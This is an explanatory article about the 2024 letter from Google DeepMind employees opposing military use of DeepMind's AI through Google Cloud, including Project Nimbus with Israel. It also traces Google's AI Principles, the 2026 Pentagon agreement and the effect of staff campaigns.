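# The 2024 Google DeepMind staff letter against Google's military contracts

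## The letter of May 2024 and the promises behind it

In an internal letter dated 16 May 2024, nearly 200 employees of Google DeepMind, Google's artificial intelligence laboratory, asked the lab's leaders to end military access to its technology. They believed that Google was selling DeepMind's AI to armed forces through its cloud business, and that these sales violated the AI Principles, the public rules for AI work that Google had issued in 2018. TIME made the letter public on 22 August 2024 and reported that the signatories made up about 5% of DeepMind's staff.

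Outsiders know the text of the letter only through TIME, which reviewed a copy, spoke to five people with knowledge of the matter, and quoted a few sentences. Accounts in other outlets, such as Engadget's *DeepMind workers urge Google to drop military contracts*, draw on TIME's article and so do not confirm it independently.

Although 5% is a small share of the staff, TIME called it a significant level of unease because AI companies compete hard for top researchers. The figure is difficult to interpret, since the magazine did not say how many employees saw the letter and chose not to sign.

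### The 2014 condition and DeepMind's loss of independence

When Google bought DeepMind, then a young London start-up, in 2014, the lab's leaders obtained a promise that their technology would never be used for military or surveillance purposes. The promise is fairly well attested. Data Center Dynamics, a trade publication, traces it to a 2015 interview with Wired in which Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, described it as one of the terms of the acquisition. In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AGI and AI in the Military*, Perrigo (2025) put it to Hassabis that he had signed a contract to this effect. Hassabis did not dispute the contract and denied only that he had compromised on it to build more powerful AI.

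The scope of the condition is much less certain. Perrigo's introduction to the interview describes a pledge about "military or weapons purposes", while the earlier accounts refer to military or surveillance purposes. None of them quotes the clause itself, so an outsider cannot tell whether Google had to enforce the condition on its customers or only follow it itself, or whether the promise was meant to still apply after a reorganisation of the lab.

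Somebody also has to enforce a promise of this kind, and DeepMind's leaders hoped that an independent ethics board would govern how their technology was used. According to 9to5Google, which drew on a profile in The Economist's 1843 magazine, Google and DeepMind signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement in the year before the acquisition. The agreement was meant to stop Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property, and to give the board sole control of any artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities) that the lab might create. Those powers are strong, but they concern a hypothetical future system far more than ordinary software sales.

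According to TIME, the board met once. It was meant to oversee the uses of DeepMind's technology, but it did not last long after that meeting. A LessWrong *Book review* of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, quotes a passage about what was probably the same meeting, held at Elon Musk's company SpaceX. Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman attended as guests and listened to DeepMind's plans. In Mallaby's telling, they then used what they had heard to "double-cross" Hassabis when OpenAI, a rival lab, was founded.

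DeepMind's leaders kept trying to secure more autonomy by other means. According to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the lab negotiated with Google for several years over an independent legal structure and more control of research decisions, until Google broke off the talks in April 2021. Fudzilla (2021) relayed that Hassabis told staff on a video call that the attempt was over, and that an ethics board drawn mainly from senior Google executives would review the lab's research and its applications. Mustafa Suleyman, a DeepMind co-founder who had moved to Google, already sat on that board, and Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, was about to join it.

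Two years later, in April 2023, Google announced that it was combining DeepMind with its other main AI team, Google Brain, under Hassabis as chief executive (Fortune, 2023). Jeff Dean, who had led Google's AI research, left management to become chief scientist. The new structure looks favourable to DeepMind, but it also made the lab responsible for the Gemini models, the core of Google's commercial AI, and so tied its work to the businesses that sell them.

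One of those businesses is Google Cloud, which rents computing, storage and AI services to outside customers, including governments and militaries. Customers agree to an acceptable use policy, which forbids uses such as violence that can cause death or serious harm. DeepMind's researchers build a model, and Google Cloud packages it with other software for a buyer that may be a bank or a ministry of defence. The researchers don't need to deal with the customer. According to TIME, DeepMind technology is "bundled" into cloud software and sold to governments and militaries, including Israel's defence ministry. One employee told the magazine in April 2024 that military work "isn't really our decision any more".

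The merger in April 2023 made the 2014 condition harder to apply, even for someone who wanted to honour it. The condition covered DeepMind's technology, but after the merger much of the lab's work came from people and research that had always been part of Google, and a single model could draw on work from both sides.

### The AI Principles of 2018

According to TIME, a company-wide policy replaced the failed ethics board. Google announced this policy, the AI Principles, on 7 June 2018. Kelleher (2018) reported in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* that the principles followed months of dispute inside the company over Project Maven, a Pentagon project that used Google's AI to analyse drone footage. Google called them "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development" and said they would affect its business decisions. The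 signatories of the 2024 letter took Google at its word and treated the principles as binding.

Most of the document consists of seven objectives, such as being socially beneficial, avoiding unfair bias and being accountable to people. The last objective bears on customers. Google undertook to limit harmful or abusive applications and set out what it would weigh when it made a technology available:

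- the primary purpose and likely use, including how readily someone could adapt the technology to a harmful one;
- whether the technology is unique or generally available;
- whether its use will have significant impact;
- whether Google is providing a general-purpose tool, integrating tools for a customer, or developing something custom.

After the objectives comes the list that the dispute of 2024 turned on. Google named four areas in which it would "not design or deploy AI":

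1. "Technologies that cause or are likely to cause overall harm." Given "a material risk of harm", Google would proceed "only where we believe that the benefits substantially outweigh the risks", and with "appropriate safety constraints".
2. Weapons, and any other technology if its "principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury" to human beings.
3. Tools that "gather or use information for surveillance violating internationally accepted norms".
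4. Any technology "whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights".

The list does not mention armed forces. The exclusions on weapons and international law depend mainly on a technology's purpose. The surveillance exclusion depends on norms that Google did not specify, and the exclusion of overall harm depends on Google's own weighing of benefits and risks.

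Directly below the list, Google said that it was "not developing AI for use in weapons" but would "continue our work with governments and the military in many other areas". It gave cybersecurity, training, military recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue as examples. It called these collaborations important and promised to look actively for more.

The AI Principles were a much weaker commitment than the 2014 condition, in which DeepMind's founders had secured a ban on all military uses. The principles prohibited only certain applications, so an army could still buy Google's AI to screen recruits or defend a network. An employee who joined DeepMind because of the 2014 promise and assumed that the AI Principles preserved it would have been mistaken.

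The mistake would have been easy to make, because the PDF version of Google's *AI Principles* available in May 2024, when the letter circulated, has the same four exclusions word for word but lacks the passage on governments and the military. The PDF closes with a notice that "this list may evolve". Google removed the exclusions altogether in February 2025, as Data Center Dynamics reported.

### Project Nimbus and the defence ministry's contract

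The letter grew out of news about Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon supply cloud computing and AI services to the Israeli state. Israel's finance ministry announced the award in April 2021 and said the defence establishment would be among the users. TIME's *Google Contract Shows Deal With Israel Defense Ministry* cites Israeli press reports indicating that the contract forbids the two companies from denying service to particular arms of the state.

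A Google spokesperson told TIME for an article of 8 April 2024 that the Nimbus contract covered government ministries "such as finance, healthcare, transportation, and education", and that the work was not directed at highly sensitive or classified military workloads relevant to weapons or intelligence. Later that month, TIME reported on a company document that listed another customer.

The document was a draft contract between Google and the Israeli Ministry of Defense, dated 27 March 2024. According to TIME, the ministry already had its own "landing zone" in Google Cloud, a secure entry point to Google's computing infrastructure where it could store and process data and use AI services. It now wanted help opening the landing zone to "multiple units". Google would advise on architecture, implementation and automation for one year from an estimated start date of 14 April. It would bill the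 ministry over $1 million, a price that included a 15% discount under the "Nimbus framework". Under the factors in Google's own principles, this kind of consulting is closer to integrating tools for a customer than to providing a general-purpose tool.

Neither party had signed the copy that TIME saw. In a comment made on the date of the draft, a Google employee wrote that the signatures would be "completed offline as it's an Israel/Nimbus deal". This suggests the parties meant to go ahead but does not prove that they did. The draft called the new work "phase 2" and referred to a landing zone that the ministry had already established, so the ministry was already a Google Cloud customer whether or not anyone signed for the expansion. No earlier report had made public a contract showing this.

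TIME's April report identified the ministry as one of the customers but did not establish how it used its access. Israeli media had recently alleged that the country's military was using an AI system to select targets for air strikes on Gaza. TIME wrote that such a system would probably need cloud infrastructure, but that there was no evidence of anyone using Google Cloud technology for targeting and that the contract did not specify any military application. Google employees told the magazine that the company had little ability to monitor what customers, especially sovereign states, do on its infrastructure. The ministry did not respond to questions, and Google declined to comment further. As far as is publicly known, the DeepMind staff who wrote their letter in May had no better information about how the ministry used its access.

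### What the signatories wrote and what they asked for

The signatories began by saying they were "concerned by recent reports of Google's contracts with military organizations". They linked to the April article on the defence ministry. They also linked to stories alleging that the Israeli military used AI for mass surveillance and to choose bombing targets in Gaza, and that the Israeli government required the country's weapons firms to buy cloud services from Google and Amazon. These claims differ considerably in strength. A company document supports the claim that the ministry was a Google customer. The stories about targeting are about the Israeli military's use of AI, and would implicate Google only if its services were part of the system.

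All the linked reports that TIME describes are about Israel, but the signatories named no military and insisted that their letter was "not about the geopolitics of any particular conflict". This may have been caution, since Google had dismissed dozens of employees that spring over protests against Nimbus. The wording also fits what they were asking for, because they objected to military customers in general, and Google had contracts with the US military as well. An engineer could share that objection without taking a position on the war in Gaza.

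The signatories based their argument, as far as TIME quotes it, on the company's stated commitments. They wrote that "any involvement with military and weapon manufacturing" affected their standing "as leaders in ethical and responsible AI" and went "against our mission statement and stated AI Principles". They wanted to ensure that Google upheld those principles. They also objected that Google, in its standard statement on Nimbus, did not deny the allegations about violence and surveillance. They were friendly towards DeepMind's own management, writing, "We believe [DeepMind's] leadership shares our concerns." This was a reasonable hope, since some of those leaders had negotiated the 2014 condition.

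The signatories made three demands. One was that DeepMind's leaders investigate the allegations that militaries and weapons manufacturers were Google Cloud users. The April report had largely settled this for the Israeli defence ministry. The allegations about weapons manufacturers rested only on press stories, and Google was in a far better position than its staff to check its customer list.

They also wanted the leaders to end military users' access to DeepMind technology. An army that rented only storage from Google could have kept doing so, which makes the demand narrower than the headline of TIME's *Workers at Google DeepMind Push Company to Drop Military Contracts* might suggest. It would still have been hard to carry out. Google had bundled the lab's technology into its cloud software, and the military users were customers of Google Cloud, over which DeepMind's leaders had no evident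 authority. If the Israeli press was right about the terms of Nimbus, cutting off the defence ministry could also have put Google in breach of contract.

The remaining demand was for a new governance body to prevent military clients from using DeepMind technology in future. DeepMind had been promised something similar in 2014. In the passages TIME quotes, the signatories appeal to the AI Principles, and only the magazine's own background account mentions the 2014 promise. But their proposed remedy matches that promise much better, because the AI Principles never barred military clients as such.

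By August 2024 Google had met none of the three demands, according to four people who spoke to TIME. Ibrahim had answered the letter at a staff meeting in June, but one of TIME's sources said employees had "received no meaningful response from leadership" and were growing more frustrated.

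## Did the contracts break the AI Principles? The letter's case and management's reply

The signatories accused Google of breaking its own rules. The accusation holds only if DeepMind's technology reaches militaries through Google Cloud, Google bears some responsibility for what those customers do with it, and the AI Principles forbid those uses. There is strong public evidence that Google supplied AI to the Israeli military, but only weak evidence of any particular forbidden use. The accusation therefore depends largely on how responsible a supplier is for its customers' actions and on what the principles meant.

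### DeepMind's technology and the Israeli military

The Israeli government treats its armed forces as part of Project Nimbus. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, quoted an official description that lists the Ministry of Defense and the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) among the bodies leading the project.

The Washington Post obtained documents about the Israeli military's requests for Google's AI, which Middle East Eye summarised in *Google facilitated AI tools for Israeli military during war on Gaza*. According to the documents, shortly after the war in Gaza began in October 2023, an employee in Google's cloud division escalated the defence ministry's requests for more access to Vertex, a platform that applies AI algorithms to customers' own data. An employee warned that Google might otherwise lose the business to Amazon. Staff asked for further access on the military's behalf in the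 spring and summer of 2024, and by that November the military had requested Gemini. Google declined to comment. The ministry's access to Vertex does not establish which models it used, but DeepMind is responsible for Gemini.

A former Google employee has also alleged, in a complaint to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, that an Israeli military contractor was using Gemini in 2024. The Jerusalem Post described the complaint, citing The Washington Post. According to the complaint, someone with an IDF email address reported a bug to Google's support staff, saying that Gemini sometimes failed to identify drones, soldiers and other objects in aerial footage. The name on the request matched an employee of CloudEx, an Israeli company that the complainant called an IDF contractor. Support staff offered suggestions and ran internal tests. The complainant said the footage came from operations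 in Gaza but gave no specific evidence.

Google replied that the account spent less than "a couple hundred dollars" a month on AI products, which made "any meaningful usage" impossible, and that its staff had given only standard help-desk information. Although small for an army, that budget could have paid for a trial. Google's video analysis service costs 15 cents a minute after 1,000 free minutes, so if the customer paid a similar rate, $200 would have covered about 22 hours of footage beyond the free allowance.

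Israeli officials have publicly praised the results. In a 2024 conference presentation, Colonel Racheli Dembinsky, the military's top IT officer, credited AI with "very significant operational effectiveness" in Gaza while the logos of Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud and Amazon Web Services appeared behind her (Fortune, 2025). According to Responsible Statecraft, the organisers had briefly listed Google as a sponsor of the conference. Ynetnews' *This is how Google changed the battlefield in Gaza* quoted Gaby Portnoy, who headed Israel's National Cyber Directorate, as saying that "phenomenal things are happening during combat" thanks to the Nimbus cloud.

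These statements are good evidence of military use, but neither official explained what Google's services did, and the Post's documents do not show it either. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that has pressed Google to act, conceded in 2026 that conclusive public evidence of specific violations "has not yet emerged for all the companies" involved.

### How far a supplier is responsible

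In its AI Principles, Google pledged not to "design or deploy" AI in the excluded areas. If an army builds its own application on a model rented from Google, Google can argue that the army designed and deployed the application.

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, rejected this separation in The Intercept's *Israeli Weapons Firms Required to Buy Cloud Services From Google and Amazon*. She argued that military operations depend on communications and data infrastructure, so a company that provides it is arguably implicated in the operations, "however indirectly". This argument would also implicate an army's electricity supplier, unless it is limited to suppliers that know about a risk or help with a particular use, rather than those that merely serve everyone.

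Under its own commitments, Google had accepted a duty to look into the risk of harm and reduce it, but not full responsibility for whatever a customer does. In the AI Principles, Google promised to "evaluate likely uses" and to consider whether it was offering a general-purpose tool or something more tailored. The company also says that it follows the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a voluntary standard under which companies should try to prevent or mitigate harms directly linked to their products through business relationships, even when they did not contribute to the harm.

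Google also knew of the human rights risk before it won the contract. The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn’t Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (2025) describes an internal assessment from early 2021, about three months before the award. Google staff warned that the company's cloud services might help someone violate human rights, and gave Israel's activity in the West Bank as an example. Business for Social Responsibility, a consultancy Google had hired to vet the deal, recommended withholding machine learning and AI from the Israeli military. Google did not answer The Intercept's detailed questions and repeated an earlier statement that it had been "very clear" about the contract.

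León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a lawyer at the Asser Institute in The Hague, told The Intercept that a court would ask whether Google "knew or should have known" that a customer was using its software for atrocities. Courts have almost no precedent on software suppliers. But staff were accusing Google of breaking a promise, which it could do without committing a crime. The 2021 assessment is damaging on that point because it shows that Google sold the services despite foreseeing the kind of misuse that worried staff.

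### Four cases under the AI Principles

The signatories objected to "any involvement with military and weapon manufacturing". This wording covers military customers, military uses and weapons, but the AI Principles treated them differently. Four hypothetical sales illustrate the difference.

The signatories' broad claim is wrong in a case such as a defence ministry buying payroll software. The customer is military, but the use is office administration, and none of the exclusions applies. Google had expressly said that it would keep working with the military on recruitment, which is no further from combat than payroll.

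An intelligence unit's use of image recognition is military, but the software is not a weapon. Whether the use breaks the principles depends on whom the unit is watching. Spotting enemy soldiers from the air is an ordinary part of war, but tracking the faces of a civilian population could well be "surveillance violating internationally accepted norms". The surveillance exclusion, unlike the one on weapons, has no "principal purpose" test, so saying that it had built the software for something harmless would not help Google much. In April 2024 +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian publication, reported that the Israeli military was using facial recognition in Google Photos to compile a "hit list" of Palestinians in Gaza. Google would not tell The Intercept whether it allowed this. Google Photos is a consumer product, so the report is not evidence about Nimbus, but it illustrates how a harmless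 tool can become a surveillance system.

The principles are harder to apply when an arms maker rents computing power. Under the Nimbus tender, two state-owned Israeli weapons manufacturers, Rafael and Israel Aerospace Industries, must buy any cloud services they need from Google or Amazon. The Intercept, which reported this in May 2024, could not establish what they bought or from which company. Rafael had announced in 2023 that it was moving some unclassified work to Amazon. Ordinary computing is neither AI nor a weapon, so renting it to Rafael would not by itself break the principles. If Rafael's engineers used Google's AI to design missile guidance, the signatories would have a much stronger argument, although Google could still say that Rafael had designed the missile.

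A system that selects targets for air strikes directly facilitates injury in any ordinary sense of the words, even if an officer approves each strike. Google would have broken the weapons exclusion if it had built one. The Israeli military's known system, Habsora, is an internal tool that has given commanders thousands of targets, and no public evidence shows that it uses Google's technology.

If an army ran its own target selector on Google's AI, whether Google had broken the exclusion would depend on whether "principal purpose or implementation" refers to the model or to the application the customer built. A general-purpose model such as Gemini has many peaceful uses, so injury will never be its principal purpose. If the test applies to the model, hardly any customer could make Google break the exclusion. If it applies to the application, the target selector is clearly excluded. The second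 reading seems better, because "implementation" adds little unless it refers to how a technology is used. But Google wrote the principles and was the only body interpreting them.

The "overall harm" exclusion gave Google even more discretion, because the company could proceed wherever it believed that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told KQED that he saw the company as a partner to "like-minded governments that share democratic values". An executive who thinks this way can count a democracy's defence as a large benefit. The consultancy's advice to withhold AI from the military suggests that at least one informed reviewer weighed the benefits and risks differently. EFF has asked Google to publish an independent human rights assessment of Nimbus, which would let outsiders check Google's judgment. EFF says that Google has repeatedly promised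 to answer its questions but has taken no meaningful action in more than a year and a half.

The signatories would have had a much easier case under the 2014 condition, because they would not have had to prove injury, illegality or net harm. Target selection is a military purpose, and an intelligence unit's image recognition is a military or surveillance one. Computing for a missile manufacturer would probably count too, so only payroll would be in much doubt. This assumes that the condition covered sales to customers and survived DeepMind's merger with Google Brain, and neither is known.

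The signatories had reason to suspect uses that would have breached the AI Principles, but they could not point to a proven breach.

### What management answered

Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, answered a question about the letter at a town hall meeting in June 2024. According to notes that TIME reviewed, she told staff that DeepMind would not design or deploy AI applications for weaponry or mass surveillance. She said that Google Cloud's terms of service and acceptable use policy legally bound its customers. She added that she was proud of Google's record on safe and responsible AI, which was why she had joined the company and stayed.

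Her assurance was narrower than the AI Principles, which also ruled out technologies that cause overall harm or whose purpose violates international law. It also concerned what DeepMind would build, while the signatories were worried about what Google Cloud was selling. A Google spokesperson had given The Intercept an assurance in almost the same words in May.

In August a Google spokesperson told TIME that the company complied with its AI Principles when developing AI and providing it to customers. The spokesperson said Nimbus was for "workloads running on our commercial cloud by Israeli government ministries", and that the ministries had agreed to follow Google's terms and acceptable use policy. The spokesperson repeated that the work was "not directed at" highly sensitive or classified workloads, or at military workloads "relevant to weapons or intelligence services".

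The signatories had already objected in their letter that this standard statement did not deny the allegations, and one of them told TIME that it was "so specifically unspecific that we are all none the wiser". The complaint is fair, because "directed at" describes a contract's purpose and leaves open what customers do under it. The denial also does not cover military workloads unrelated to weapons or intelligence. According to the internal documents that The Intercept obtained, Nimbus would carry unclassified work for both the defence ministry and Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security agency, while a separate contract called "Natrolite" would cover classified work. Google could therefore truthfully say that Nimbus was not for classified workloads and still have a security agency as a customer. It did not respond when The Intercept asked about its role in Natrolite.

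By August, none of the staff's three demands had been met, and they had only management's assurance about customer terms. That assurance is meaningful only if the terms apply to Israel and Google can detect a breach and act on it.

### Whether Google's terms bind Israel

The acceptable use policy restricts military force less than management's answer suggests. In the version in force when the letter circulated, Google (2023) barred customers from engaging in "illegal activity", such as "violence that can cause death, serious harm, or injury". Read as a ban on illegal violence, the clause does not plainly cover an air strike that is lawful under the laws of war. Other clauses forbid customers to violate people's legal rights or use the services for any "invasive" purpose, and these might cover mass surveillance.

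It is also doubtful that the ordinary terms govern Nimbus. The Intercept's December 2024 article *Documents Contradict Google’s Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* cites a 63-page contract overview on the Israeli government's procurement website. According to the overview, Israel adjusted the suppliers' service agreements, and "the Adjusted Terms of Service are the only terms that shall apply". In December 2020 a Google lawyer, Edward du Boulay, warned executives that winning would mean accepting a "non negotiable contract on terms favourable to the government", and that the government could then impose changes unilaterally.

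Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, nevertheless told employees on 30 October 2024 that everything on the company's public cloud was subject to its acceptable use policy and terms of service. Asked about the contradiction, a Google spokesperson said the company had been "very clear" about the terms governing Nimbus and that "nothing has changed", but declined to discuss the adjusted terms. Israel's finance ministry called those terms confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how they differ from the standard ones. They may keep some of the same prohibitions.

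A second internal report, which Google staff drafted after the company won the bid, suggests that Israel did accept the acceptable use policy. The staff saw a "relatively low risk" of a breach because a government "should not be posting harmful content itself". They seem to have had illegal images and computer viruses in mind, not military operations. They also noted that any conflict between Google's terms and the government's requirements would be resolved in the way "most advantageous to the customer". So Google may be right that its policy applies, but the policy may place few limits on what Israel can do.

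### Whether Google could see a breach and act on it

Google's staff expected to have "very limited visibility" into how Israel would use the services, according to the 2021 assessment. Google workers had given TIME a similar account, citing customers' privacy as the reason. Nimbus added a further barrier because Google was to set up a team of Israeli employees with security clearances, who would receive information from the state that they could not share with the rest of the company.

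It is partly a good thing that cloud providers see little of their customers' work, since few hospitals or banks would rent servers from a company that read their files. But a provider that cannot inspect this work cannot cite its terms of use as proof that nobody is misusing the service. Providers do sometimes learn what a customer is doing. If the complaint about the drone footage is accurate, a support team learned that a customer with a military email address wanted Gemini to recognise soldiers, and treated the request as a routine technical question.

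Even a proven breach might not have allowed Google to cut Israel off. According to the 2021 assessment, the company could not restrict which services and information the government, including the defence ministry, moved to the cloud. Customers could use the services for any purpose that did not break the laws that applied to them, and the contract was solely under Israeli jurisdiction. When reporters asked whether Google or Amazon could end the service, a finance ministry lawyer said that under the tender requirements "the answer is no".

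In October 2025, +972 Magazine, the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call and The Guardian published a joint investigation based on leaked finance ministry documents, including what they described as a finalised version of the contract. They reported that the contract bars Google and Amazon from suspending Israel's access even when its use breaches their terms of service, and that a company that did so would face legal action and heavy financial penalties. They also reported that if a foreign court secretly ordered a company to hand over Israeli data, the company would alert Israel by sending it a small payment whose amount matched the foreign country's telephone dialling code.

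In Android Authority's *Google calls allegations of 'secret code' in international cloud services deal 'absurd'* (2025), Google said that the accusations were false. It called the implication that it was involved in illegal activity "absurd", and added that "an RFP does not reflect a final contract", referring to the document in which a government invites bids. That is a reasonable point about The Intercept's tender documents, since parties can change terms before they sign, but it does not answer reporters who say they have the finalised contract. Google's denial was also most specific about breaking the law, and a promise never to suspend a customer can be legal. Google declined to say which of Israel's demands it had accepted. The finance ministry said that the companies had "stringent contractual obligations" and that the agreements were confidential.

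### Microsoft's decision to withdraw services

Microsoft, which also sells cloud services to Israel's defence ministry, has shown that a supplier can enforce its terms. In May 2025, however, Microsoft (2025) initially reported that two reviews, one by an outside firm, had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used Microsoft's technology to harm people or had broken the company's terms. Microsoft admitted that it could not see what customers did on their own servers or on other companies' clouds.

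On 6 August The Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls, gathered through mass surveillance, on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft opened a new review nine days later. On 25 September Brad Smith, its vice chair and president, told employees that the company had disabled certain storage and AI services for a unit within Israel's defence ministry (*Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith 2025). Reviewers had used Microsoft's own financial records, internal documents and messages, without opening any of the customer's files. They found evidence supporting parts of The Guardian's report, such as the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands.

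Microsoft's case bears on the DeepMind staff's first demand, which was for an investigation. Google could not plausibly have refused one on privacy grounds alone, because a company can learn a good deal from its own accounts and correspondence. But the case is also a reason not to trust an internal review too readily. Microsoft had looked and found nothing until journalists published precise allegations, and Smith acknowledged that some of the journalists' sources had information Microsoft could not access.

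Microsoft also had more freedom to act. Separate contracts governed its work with the Israeli state, and according to the October 2025 investigation, Google and Amazon won Nimbus partly because they accepted restrictions that Microsoft would not. The withdrawal may not have ended the surveillance, since intelligence sources told The Guardian that Israel planned to move the recordings to Amazon's cloud.

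Microsoft completed its inquiry in June 2026 without changing its findings, although The Decoder noted that nobody had examined the contents of the military data. Arab News' *Microsoft to tighten human rights controls following inquiry* reports that the remedies include stronger reviews before Microsoft signs contracts. A supplier has most of its bargaining power before it signs. Google was at that stage with Nimbus in early 2021, when its staff recommended that the company "secure additional assurances" against human rights abuses before going ahead. The Intercept could not establish whether Israel ever gave any.

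## What staff pressure has changed at Google since 2018

Google's employees have no formal say over which customers the company serves, but they can press it to drop a contract. A DeepMind researcher quoted in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) said that staff leverage had never been "very direct". The researcher said it had always meant pointing out a problem and "making the cost to continue these controversial projects high enough" that the company gave up.

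Employees have pressed Google to drop military work through petitions, resignations and, since 2025, a union. Google gave up Project Maven after employees campaigned against it in 2018. As far as is publicly known, staff pressure has not ended a military contract since.

### Petitions from 2018 to 2024

A petition does the company no direct harm, but it matters because managers know that the people who sign it may later resign, refuse work or talk to journalists.

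In April 2018 The New York Times reported that more than 3,100 employees had signed a letter asking Sundar Pichai to pull Google out of Project Maven. They made up just under 4% of the staff of Alphabet, Google's parent company, which then had about 80,000 employees. Several people also resigned, according to Nolan. In June Google told staff that it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019, and a few days later it published its AI Principles. That October it dropped out of the competition for a much larger Pentagon cloud contract, worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure that the work would fit the principles that the Maven campaign had led to.

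On 16 April 2024 employees staged sit-ins against Project Nimbus at Google's offices in New York and in Sunnyvale, California. Police arrested nine people, and Google dismissed 28 employees the next day. No Tech for Apartheid, the campaign behind the sit-ins, said the total had reached around 50 within about a week. Google said everyone it dismissed had taken part in disruptive activity, while the campaign said some had only been bystanders.

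The DeepMind letter is dated exactly one month after the sit-ins, and its signatories kept to an internal appeal.

Nolan reports that current and former employees told Fortune that staff had lost bargaining power since 2018, which they blamed on cost-cutting, spending on AI and layoffs across the technology industry. Their account is plausible for Google as a whole but less so for DeepMind. Steinhorn (2026) writes in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that the lab has had no layoffs in years because it worries so much about losing researchers. Steinhorn relies mainly on union supporters, who have an interest in making their position look strong, but the competition for AI researchers is real.

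### The end of the exclusions and the 2026 Pentagon agreement

On 4 February 2025 Google removed the four exclusions from its AI Principles. Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, and James Manyika, a Google senior vice president, explained the change in a company blog post, arguing that AI had become a general-purpose technology used by billions of people and that global competition to lead in it was under way. They believed that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together on AI that protects people, promotes growth and supports national security.

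These are reasons for working with governments, which the 2018 principles already allowed. They don't explain why Google had to drop its exclusion of weapons, unless its leaders expected national security work to include them. The new principles have no list of forbidden applications. Google promises to proceed where the likely benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks, with appropriate human oversight and in line with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. The 2024 signatories could accuse Google of breaking a specific rule, but since the change, employees with the same complaint have mostly had to argue that Google weighed the benefits and risks badly.

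In early 2026 the Pentagon pressed AI companies to let it use their models for any lawful purpose. Alex Turner, a DeepMind research scientist, wrote a petition asking Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a co-leader of Gemini, to oppose such terms. About 250 people at DeepMind and Google Research signed it within a day or two. In April more than 600 Google employees signed an open letter asking Pichai to refuse classified military work.

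At the end of that month, Google signed the 2026 Pentagon agreement, which allows the US Department of Defense to use Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". The law of war permits much of what the old exclusions ruled out. For example, a missile designed to kill enemy soldiers can be lawful, although its principal purpose is to injure people.

Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) quotes a statement to The New York Times in which Google spokeswoman Jenn Crider defended the agreement. Crider said Google remained committed to a consensus against using AI for "domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weaponry without appropriate human oversight". According to Turner, the agreement says the Pentagon should not do certain things, but this wording is not binding. The commitment Crider described also covers only domestic surveillance, and it allows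 autonomous weapons if somebody judges the human oversight to be appropriate.

Nolan reports that OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon agreed to similar contracts, while Anthropic refused. If Google had refused too, the Pentagon would still have had several suppliers.

### Whether numbers explain the outcomes

The four campaigns differed greatly in size, but a larger share of signatures did not reliably bring a better result.

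| Campaign | Signatures | Relevant workforce | Share | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, 2018 | Over 3,100 | Alphabet, about 80,000 | Just under 4% | Google did not renew the contract |
| The letter, 2024 | Nearly 200 | DeepMind, about 4,000 (implied by TIME's 5%) | About 5% | Google had met no demand by August 2024 |
| Petition to Jeff Dean, 2026 | About 250 | DeepMind and Google Research, combined size unknown | Unknown | Google signed the Pentagon agreement |
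| Open letter to Pichai, 2026 | Over 600 | Alphabet, about 190,000 | About 0.3% | Google signed the Pentagon agreement |

The 2024 letter drew a slightly larger share of DeepMind's staff than the Maven letter drew of Alphabet's, but it achieved much less. The number of signatures fits the outcomes better, since thousands of people signed the Maven letter and nearly 200 signed the 2024 one. But the 2024 signatories worked at the lab responsible for Gemini, and many would have been hard to replace.

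The type of contract probably explains part of the difference. Google could end its work on Maven by letting the contract run out. Nimbus was already under way in 2024, and according to leaked documents Google could not suspend Israel's access. This does not explain the outcome in 2026, when the Pentagon agreement was new and Google could have declined it. But by then the company had removed its own rule against weapons work, and its main rivals were accepting the same terms. Its leaders also wanted this business more than in 2018.

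The 2026 open letter may also have been a weak warning. In July, union leaders delivered a petition for protection against layoffs to Pichai and three other executives. It had 4,500 signatures, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *4,500 Google employees sign petition demanding layoff protections* (2026). That is about 2.4% of Alphabet's workforce, and about seven times as many people as signed the open letter against classified military work. The petition's organisers may have had more time to collect names. Still, Google's managers could reasonably conclude that most employees would not risk much over work for the Pentagon.

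Staff pressure had some effect on the Pentagon. In March 2026 The New York Times reported that some officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped Maven after protests. Some feared that Google would agree to terms and later back out. A former official said that Dean and other Google researchers had added to the concern by signing a recent court brief in support of Anthropic, which was suing the Department of Defense. These doubts did not prevent the agreement, and they may have given Google's leaders a reason to show that the company was now a dependable supplier.

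Google also stopped bidding for a drone contract, apparently because of an ethics review. The decision suggests that the company still turns down some military work, but no public evidence connects it to a staff campaign.

### Resignations

An employee who resigns takes away skills that the company may struggle to replace. Threatening to resign is usually more useful than resigning, because managers can still prevent the loss.

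In July 2026, after leaving DeepMind over the Pentagon agreement, Turner described a strategy he had built on this point. He thought Google had learned to withstand petitions, sit-ins and strikes, and would not care much if 100 ordinary research engineers quit. But AI projects depend heavily on a few people who are very hard to replace. He reasoned that ten of them might be enough to change Pichai's mind, and perhaps only one if that person was Dean.

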